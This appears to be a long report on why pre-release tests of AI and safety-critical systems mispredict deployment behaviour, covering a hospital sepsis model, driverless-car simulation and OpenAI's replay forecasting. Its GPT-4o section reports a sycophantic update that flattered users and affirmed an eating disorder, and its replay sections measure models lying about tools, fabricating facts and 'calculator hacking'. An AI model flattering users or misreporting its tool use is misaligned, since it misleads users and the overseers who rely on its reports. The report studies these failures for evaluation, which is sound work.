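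Under some conditions, models with better test scores can even do worse in use. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training labels can cause this when the data also contain many features irrelevant to the right answer. A model that fits the wrong labels has to rely on irrelevant features, and this reliance may do little harm until those features change.

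A ranking of models that is reliable on average can also hide a reversal for particular groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for examples that the higher-scoring models tended to get wrong. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. Finding some reversals is not surprising, because the researchers were looking for them, and a hospital might not have been able to name the groups beforehand. But the examples within a group shared recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

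*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that if the best model on familiar data is also the best on shifted data, the test set probably contains no harmful shortcut, so it cannot measure whether models avoid one. Stanford HAI gives an example of such a shortcut. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for chest tubes, which many of the patients already had because doctors insert them after diagnosis. The model could then miss the condition in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

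Salaudeen and colleagues therefore recommend test sets on which the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not hold. Such test sets are reasonable for studying shortcuts. But they would have the same weakness as WILDS as an estimate of how often rankings fail in practice, because researchers would again have chosen the data because it shows the failure.

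### The Epic sepsis model

One of the clearest examples of a gap between a developer's test and real use comes from hospitals. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

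Researchers judge sepsis prediction models by the AUC, the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions. Later studies found similar results, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) puts the combined AUC at 0.65.

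New patients were only part of the reason. A member of the Michigan team said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise. The two evaluations therefore tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection.

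Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the second did better at all four systems.

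| Health system | AUC of second version | Score threshold that catches 60% of included cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's test was a fair guide. Local tuning may be the reason, but because all four systems tuned the model, its effect cannot be separated from that of the improved design. Large differences between hospitals remained. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so Emory's threshold would have missed many more cases at Michigan.

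The last column shows how excluding patients can make a result look better. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. They then had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. If those patients count as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

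The model may also have influenced the labels used to grade it. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but they consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version.

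### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing on real users removes several of these problems, since nobody has to imagine or clean the cases, but it did not prevent a well-known failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

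The update had generally done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding and personality, among other areas. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI chose to trust the evaluation and A/B results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call."

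By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Rarity explains little of this, since the change in behaviour was noticeable within days. Distribution shift may have contributed, because OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and its tests did not yet reflect that. The larger problem was what OpenAI measured. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test then used the same kind of ratings as one measure of success. If people like flattery, a flattering model will pass that test, and a larger sample would only have made the result look more certain.

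The ratings also came too early to show some of the harm. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can approve of each reply and still be worse off after weeks of them. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to try some updates with volunteers before release.

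## Producing rare events in simulation

Recorded data contain few rare events, but a simulator can produce them on demand without putting anyone at risk. Developers then have to work out how often the simulated failures would happen in reality, and whether the simulated events resemble real ones closely enough for the results to apply.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that driverless cars have progressed slowly because dangerous events are rare, not because of the shape of the "long tail" of unusual situations that engineers often blame. Dangerous events are so infrequent, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contain almost no information about them, a problem Liu and Feng call the **curse of rarity**. It gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

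A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training software calculates which change to the network would improve its result on each example in a batch, then averages those changes. If one example in a million shows a dangerous event, a batch of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none. The ordinary examples still change the network in various ways, so most of each step is noise with respect to safety.

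Liu and Feng prove a lower limit on this noise. Let *ρ* be the share of dangerous examples, and suppose the contributions of the ordinary ones cancel out on average. Setting the ordinary contributions to zero would then leave the average step unchanged. If dangerous and ordinary examples make contributions of similar size, keeping the ordinary ones multiplies the variance of the step by at least 1/*ρ*, or a million in this example. Liu and Feng expect the sizes to be roughly similar at the start of training, when the network's settings are still random. Each tenfold drop in the frequency of dangerous examples raises the variance at least tenfold. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

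Ignoring the ordinary examples removes noise but does not add dangerous ones. Standard methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, while the imbalance in driving often exceeds a million to one.

Testing has a similar problem. If a system fails in a share *p* of runs, *N* simulated runs will produce about *Np* failures. The relative error is about 1/√(*Np*), as it was for Kalra and Paddock's count of deaths, so a tester who wants a relative error of *ε* needs

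*N* ≈ 1/(*pε*²)

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with an error of 10% takes 100 million simulation runs, enough to produce about 100 failures.

### Importance sampling

Testers can avoid most of those runs with **importance sampling**. Write *x* for everything that happens in one run, P(*x*) for its natural probability, and *f*(*x*) for the outcome, which is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the sum over all possible runs:

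*p* = Σ P(*x*) *f*(*x*)

Now choose another distribution, *q*(*x*), in which dangerous runs are frequent, and both multiply and divide by it:

*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [P(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

The total is the same, but it is now an average over runs drawn from *q*. The tester draws these runs and counts each failure as P(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure, a number called its weight.

Suppose a car crashes only if another driver runs a red light, which happens at one crossing in 10,000, while a parked van hides that driver, which is true at one crossing in 100. If the two are independent, the crash rate is one in a million. The tester makes another driver run the light in one run out of five and puts a van in half of all runs, so one run in ten ends in a crash. Each crash has the same weight:

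(0.0001 ÷ 0.2) × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 0.00001

About 90 of 900 runs will end in a crash. Weighting each crash by 0.00001 gives an estimated crash rate of 90 × 0.00001 ÷ 900, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. The relative error is √(0.9 ÷ (900 × 0.1)), or 10%, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

An ideal *q* would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing *p*, so practical methods try to approximate it.

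The approximation can go wrong without any warning. Suppose the same car also crashes when a load falls off a truck in a certain way, which happens at two crossings in a million, and the tester has not made such falls more common in the simulation. The true crash rate is then three in a million. In 900 runs, the chance of even one such crash is about 0.2%, so the tester will almost always report a rate near one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. If a falling load did cause a crash in a run with no van and no red-light runner, that crash would have a weight of about 2.5, and the estimate would jump to roughly 2,750 in a million. The method is correct on average only because a few very large overestimates balance many underestimates. If *q* excludes falling loads altogether, those overestimates never occur and the average is wrong too.

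*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". Observing many failures doesn't protect against it, since all 90 crashes in the example are of the kind the tester already knew about. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the problem by mapping the regions where a system fails, so that testers can check how much of those regions the sampling has reached.

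Long simulations create another difficulty, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for each choice the tester has altered. Suppose each altered choice multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight, which determines how many runs the tester needs, is 1.25 after one choice, about 9 after ten and about 5 billion after a hundred. In an earlier, longer version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng give this growth as the reason most such tests of driving had covered only simple scenes.

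An alternative called **splitting**, or subset simulation, leaves the probabilities unaltered. The tester sets a series of increasingly dangerous thresholds, such as shorter and shorter times to a collision, then copies and continues the runs that pass each threshold and drops the rest. This can break a one-in-a-million event into six stages, each with a one-in-ten probability that is easy to estimate. The hard part is choosing thresholds that lead towards the failure.

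### Accelerated tests of driving systems

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used importance sampling on complete driving systems, including the neural networks that interpret camera images. They simulated about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California with six vehicles. One was under test, and the other five imitated human drivers recorded on the same road. A run counted as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a set threshold.

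O'Kelly and colleagues searched for a good *q* by running a batch of simulations, picking out the most dangerous, shifting the distribution towards them and repeating the process. The search moved towards simulations in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove about 20% faster. It adjusted roughly 500 variables, and the researchers limited how far each could move, partly to keep the weights stable and partly to keep the drivers' behaviour reasonably human.

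The resulting distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. This comparison excludes the runs used in the search, which numbered 500,000 for a system that relied on lidar (laser distance measurement) and 20,000 for one that used a camera. For the camera system, O'Kelly and colleagues then estimated the rate of dangerous events with 50,000 runs of each method.

| Time to collision that counts as dangerous | Accelerated estimate, per 100,000 runs | Plain estimate, per 100,000 runs |
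|---|---|---|
| 0.22 seconds | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 seconds | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 seconds | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 seconds | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The accelerated estimates have smaller relative errors than the plain ones in the first three rows, but they are lower in all four. This could be chance, because the rows overlap and an event below 0.22 seconds counts in all of them. Under-coverage could also produce this pattern. With the lidar system, the accelerated estimates at the two widest thresholds were 12% and 19% below those from 1.3 million plain runs.

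A speed-up of 20 is small next to the factor of 100,000 in the red-light example. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues reported a much larger speed-up in *Nature*, using a method they called **dense reinforcement learning**. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Here the software controlled the traffic around the tested car and learned when to drive dangerously. The training was "dense" because it discarded the long stretches in which nothing dangerous could happen, which reduces variance as Liu and Feng's theorem describes.

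In the study, real cars drove among virtual traffic on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method cut the miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. The release's headline gives the saving in time and cost as a factor of 1,000.

The group has since proposed a safety test for outside assessors based on the approach. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how it keeps the weights manageable. At each moment, for each nearby vehicle, the simulator multiplies the natural probability of every possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results. Only the vehicle with the highest total becomes more aggressive.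 The others behave naturally, so their ratios equal 1 and don't change the product.

In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu and colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 simulated trips around a test course gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The trips also exposed faults the testers had not been looking for. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around a vehicle that was edging in, hit a software error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

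This result is little evidence of how well the method would work on a car that rarely crashes. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in some 33,000 miles, compared with about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The simulator also estimates the danger of each manoeuvre by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car, so it may not emphasise situations that people handle easily but the car does not.

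Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware on 14 predefined driving skills. For one skill, handling a vehicle cutting in, they took 11,701 real examples and ranked possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake compared with human drivers. They left out cases that were trivial or impossible to survive. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases and an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane in 71%.

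They tested basic skills partly because an earlier study had found that over 90% of driverless car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That finding is evidence against the idea that rare situations cause most failures. But most driving happens in ordinary conditions, so unusual conditions could still be riskier per mile.

### Searching for failures without measuring their rate

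A developer who wants to fix a system may care more about finding its failures than about knowing how often they occur. **Adaptive stress testing**, described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), searches a simulator for the most likely way to make a system fail. Likelihood matters because almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into it at the last moment, and finding such crashes would not help the developer.

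The search uses reinforcement learning to control the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the actions of other drivers. The reward function penalises a run that ends without a failure according to how far it was from one. At every step, it also adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable of the runs that end in failure scores highest.

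Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched each of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for a near collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to the first instruction, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when starting to climb.

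The search chose the pilots' actions to cause near collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. When other researchers simulated nearly 6 million encounters without such a search, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The search found no near collisions in the other 82 encounters, but that doesn't show the system was safe in them. Lee and colleagues point out that a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

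An extension of the method compares two systems by running both at once and searching for situations in which the new one fails and the old one does not. This is suited to checking software releases, such as the one after which Waymo's cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses, provided the simulator includes the relevant situation.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided and to repeat the same kind of failure. They found a wider range of failures after adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

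Most early demonstrations used simple driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a commercial self-driving truck system from Torc Robotics, which supported the work. In the test scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random noise, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. At that rate, the 100 million runs in the earlier example would take one machine about 150 years.

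After training on 1,000 runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, but the collisions followed only a few patterns. Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, a type of generative model often used for images, and repeatedly trained it on the 30% of noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together. It caused collisions in only about 3% of 300 runs, but those collisions were more varied and resulted from noise that was far more probable. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine collisions, and the other five were failures of the planning software.

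Warner and colleagues used the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the noise in the truck's real sensors. A truck with better sensors might never encounter the noise that caused these collisions, so these percentages do not estimate how often the truck would crash.

### Generative simulators

The simulators described so far vary the behaviour of vehicles and the noise in sensors within a world that programmers have built. A flood or an animal on the road appears only if someone has modelled it. Generative simulators instead use a **world model**, a neural network that learns from video to predict how a scene will continue and respond to actions.

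In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can control a simulated scene by specifying the car's driving actions, arranging the road layout, traffic signals and other road users, or describing the weather and time of day in words. They can also supply an ordinary dashcam video. The model produces the camera images and lidar measurements that a Waymo car would receive in that scene, so the driving software can respond as it would on the road.

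The world model lets engineers change what happened in a recorded drive, for example to find out whether a car that yielded at a junction could safely have gone ahead. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings work well near the original route, but their images degrade in areas the cameras didn't record. The world model fills in those areas with plausible content.

It can also generate events that no Waymo car has recorded, because Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo published them about two months before one of its cars continued into a real flood. It presents these simulations as preparation for rare situations, but its announcement gives no measurements of how realistic they are.

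Generating a scene from a written prompt also doesn't show how likely that scene is in the real world. A hundred simulated floods might show how often the car fails in floods like those (*r*ₖ in the weighted sum), but not how often floods occur (*p*ₖ). Without *p*ₖ, a tester cannot calculate the weights that importance sampling requires.

### Checking events that nobody has recorded

Extra runs reduce random error but don't correct errors in the simulator. In the red-light example, suppose drivers run the light at one crossing in 5,000, but the simulator assumes one in 10,000. The estimated crash rate will be half the true one, whether the tester uses 900 runs or 900 million. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on an accurate model of normal traffic, though they expect the search to find useful dangerous scenarios even when that model is wrong.

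*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, distinguishes two ways to check realism. A direct check compares the simulated conditions with real ones, for example by measuring how similar their statistics are. An indirect check runs the same system under both conditions and compares its behaviour.

Before adding any aggressive behaviour, Liu and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with Michigan's crash records. The simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the records, and a similar mix of crash types. The simulated drivers crash because they occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and Liu and colleagues adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The agreement therefore shows mainly that the adjustment worked. A stronger test would be to predict crashes in a city whose records were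 not used in the adjustment.

*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) checks a generative simulator directly by comparing the speeds, accelerations and times to collision of 1,715 simulated vehicles with those of the real vehicles in the recordings. But matching a recording does not guarantee that traffic will respond correctly when the tested car does something new. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that the most common measure, the distance between predicted and recorded paths, is a poor guide to how well a simulator performs once vehicles react to one another. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, warns that a video can look perfect and still show something physically impossible.

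Indirect checks are closer to what a tester needs to know. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran one driving system on a real route, in a standard simulator, and in a simulator with images reconstructed from real camera footage. The car's path was closer to its real path in the reconstructed simulator than in the standard one. This evidence is preliminary, from three runs in each setting.

The electric car maker Xiaomi compared six versions of its driving software in a world model and in real vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the versions ranked in the same order in both, for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. Two unrelated rankings of six would match only once in 720 times, so the simulator clearly captures real differences between the versions. The strength of the relationship is much less certain. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84 (presumably negative because a better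 score on one measure means a lower value on the other), but with only six versions, a correlation of −0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to −0.99.

Late braking is also common enough to count in real vehicles, which made the comparison possible. No such comparison is possible for a tornado or an elephant. A tester can check parts of such a scene, such as whether simulated lidar responds to standing water as real lidar does, or withhold the few recorded examples of a rare event and see whether the simulator reproduces them. Waymo considers simulations based on real dashcam footage its most realistic, but the footage contains no lidar data and shows how the scene developed around a different car. Many tests lack even these partial checks. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that some studies report failure rates from simulation without evidence that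 those rates reflect real outcomes. It cites an analysis of the CARLA Leaderboard, a popular simulated driving benchmark, which found that the scoring counts many failures the tested car did not cause and misses some types of accident that could happen on real roads.

The lack of a real comparison matters less when the simulated car fails than when it succeeds. Autoware's developers could trace the roundabout stall to a fault in their software and fix it, even if no real driver would have edged in at exactly that angle. If a car stops correctly at a simulated flood, developers have no fault to trace. The car may be able to handle floods, or the simulated water may lack whatever would confuse it in a real one.

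## Replaying real use through a new system

In a replay, developers run a new system on recordings of real use to see what it would have done. A random sample of recordings contains fog, cyclists and strange questions in their natural proportions, so developers don't have to estimate how often these occur, as they would with a simulator. The results are valid only up to the point where the new system's actions would have changed what happened next.

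### Recorded drives

Developers of driverless cars record the sensor measurements and the car's movements during a drive. They can later feed the measurements to new software as if the drive were happening again, which engineers call log replay. This works well for testing perception. If a pedestrian stood at the kerb in the recording, the new software should detect that pedestrian, whatever it would have made the car do next.

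Replay works less well for driving decisions, because the other road users in a recording cannot react. Suppose the recorded car held a steady 15 metres per second with another car 16 metres behind it. The new software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. After four seconds, the tested car is 16 metres behind its recorded position, and the following car, which repeats its recorded path, hits it. The replay shows a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided by slowing down.

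A recording can also hide a failure. If another driver made room because the car in the recording signalled, the replay will show that driver making room even if the new software doesn't signal.

Replay is therefore most reliable up to the first moment at which the new software decides differently. That is often enough to find a fault. For example, replaying recorded stops for school buses through Waymo's August 2025 release could have shown the software deciding to move off while the bus's lights were flashing. An engineer could see that this decision was wrong without knowing what happened next.

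To continue beyond that moment, developers have to replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, and they have to generate what the sensors would have measured from the car's new position. The result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### Shadow mode

Developers can also run new software in shadow mode, where it receives live input but cannot act on it. The software receives the car's sensor data and chooses when to steer and brake, but a person or an older version of the software drives. Developers compare the two sets of decisions and examine where they differ. Shadow mode tests the software in current conditions instead of on old recordings, and it shows whether the software runs fast enough on the car's own computer.

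A disagreement does not show which decision was better, and there is no disagreement when both make the same mistake. Small errors also cannot build up in shadow mode. Suppose the new software steers slightly to the right, enough to move the car 5 centimetres sideways every second, and does not correct for it. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software starts from a good position each time and its error always looks tiny. If the software were driving a car with 80 centimetres to spare on each side, the car would cross the line after 16 seconds.

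For the same reason, a million miles in shadow mode do not count as a million miles without a crash. The software never controlled the car, so it could not have crashed it.

### Deployment Simulation

A recorded conversation with a chatbot has the same weakness as a recorded drive. Once a new model gives a different answer, the user's next message may no longer make sense. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replay only one reply from each conversation. Their method, Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, has five steps:

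1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions that another model uses to grade each kind, and record the resulting rates as forecasts.
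5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the audit missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

The forecast is the weighted sum of the new model's failure rates (*r*ₖ), with weights set by how often each situation came up when people used the old model (*p*ₖ). It should be accurate if people use both models in much the same way.

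Replay removes the need to invent prompts, but someone still has to recognise misbehaviour in the replies. Replay would have tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update on the personal conversations that OpenAI's tests underrepresented. To catch the problem, auditors would still have had to count flattery as a fault, and a single reply would not have shown harm that develops over weeks. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments.

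The final check can also overlook grading errors, because it uses the same graders before and after release. If a grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast can still look accurate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases.

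They compared replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. One assumes every rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in launch decisions, but they cover only nine kinds of disallowed content.

Across three releases, the rates of those nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Much of that difference comes from three cases involving extremist content. No model produced any on the hard prompts, so the hard prompts predicted no change and were wrong all three times. Replay was right all three times, but possibly by luck, because its predicted rates differed by only 0.5 or 0.6 per 100,000 replies, or about one reply in a sample of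 200,000. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. Neither did much better than chance on the 14 smaller changes, where replay was right eight times and the hard prompts nine.

Replay also predicts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from nearly perfect to very poor.

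| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

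The method's clearest success is detecting the threefold rise in lying about tools, which includes inventing search results. A company that relied on the previous model's rate would have missed the increase.

The clearest failure is **calculator hacking**, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that replaying earlier conversations through GPT-5.1 would have exposed it before release, even though nobody had been looking for it. But their forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was 21 times too low, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

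Across all 20 categories, replay did not beat the assumption of no change on the statistical score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Replay's forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split is limited evidence for replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

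Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The second set beat the hard prompts in eight of nine categories, or six after the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

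OpenAI has since had trouble repeating the check. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, included replay estimates and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the real rates because it had changed the replay software too much since making them.

### Changed conversations and unrealistic replays

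Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay environment rather than from changes in what people wrote. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it was in use. Any difference between the rate in that replay and the real rate must come from the environment, apart from chance. The difference between that replay and the one on GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations. The team suspects that the main fault was generating replies with different software from the production system's, which they have since corrected.

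Changed conversations had the smaller effect, which is evidence against treating distribution shift as the main gap between tests and use, but the shift was mild. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were consecutive models in the same product, released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how accurate forecasts would be after a sudden change in what a model can do. The 20 categories were also common enough to count, so the comparison provides no evidence about how much rare events matter.

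For the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during that time, so changes in use explain only an unknown share of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

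### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can replay only old conversations, so they face a much larger distribution shift. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

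Two to three years of change in how people use chatbots therefore did limited damage to the average forecast, but much more to forecasts of behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all forms of misalignment, most of which are among the six, unless they averaged the errors differently. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. It is also expected, because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled contained no more than two user messages, and few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to carry out long tasks.

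Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the rate in real use. An old conversation can trigger a new fault if it contains the right kind of request.

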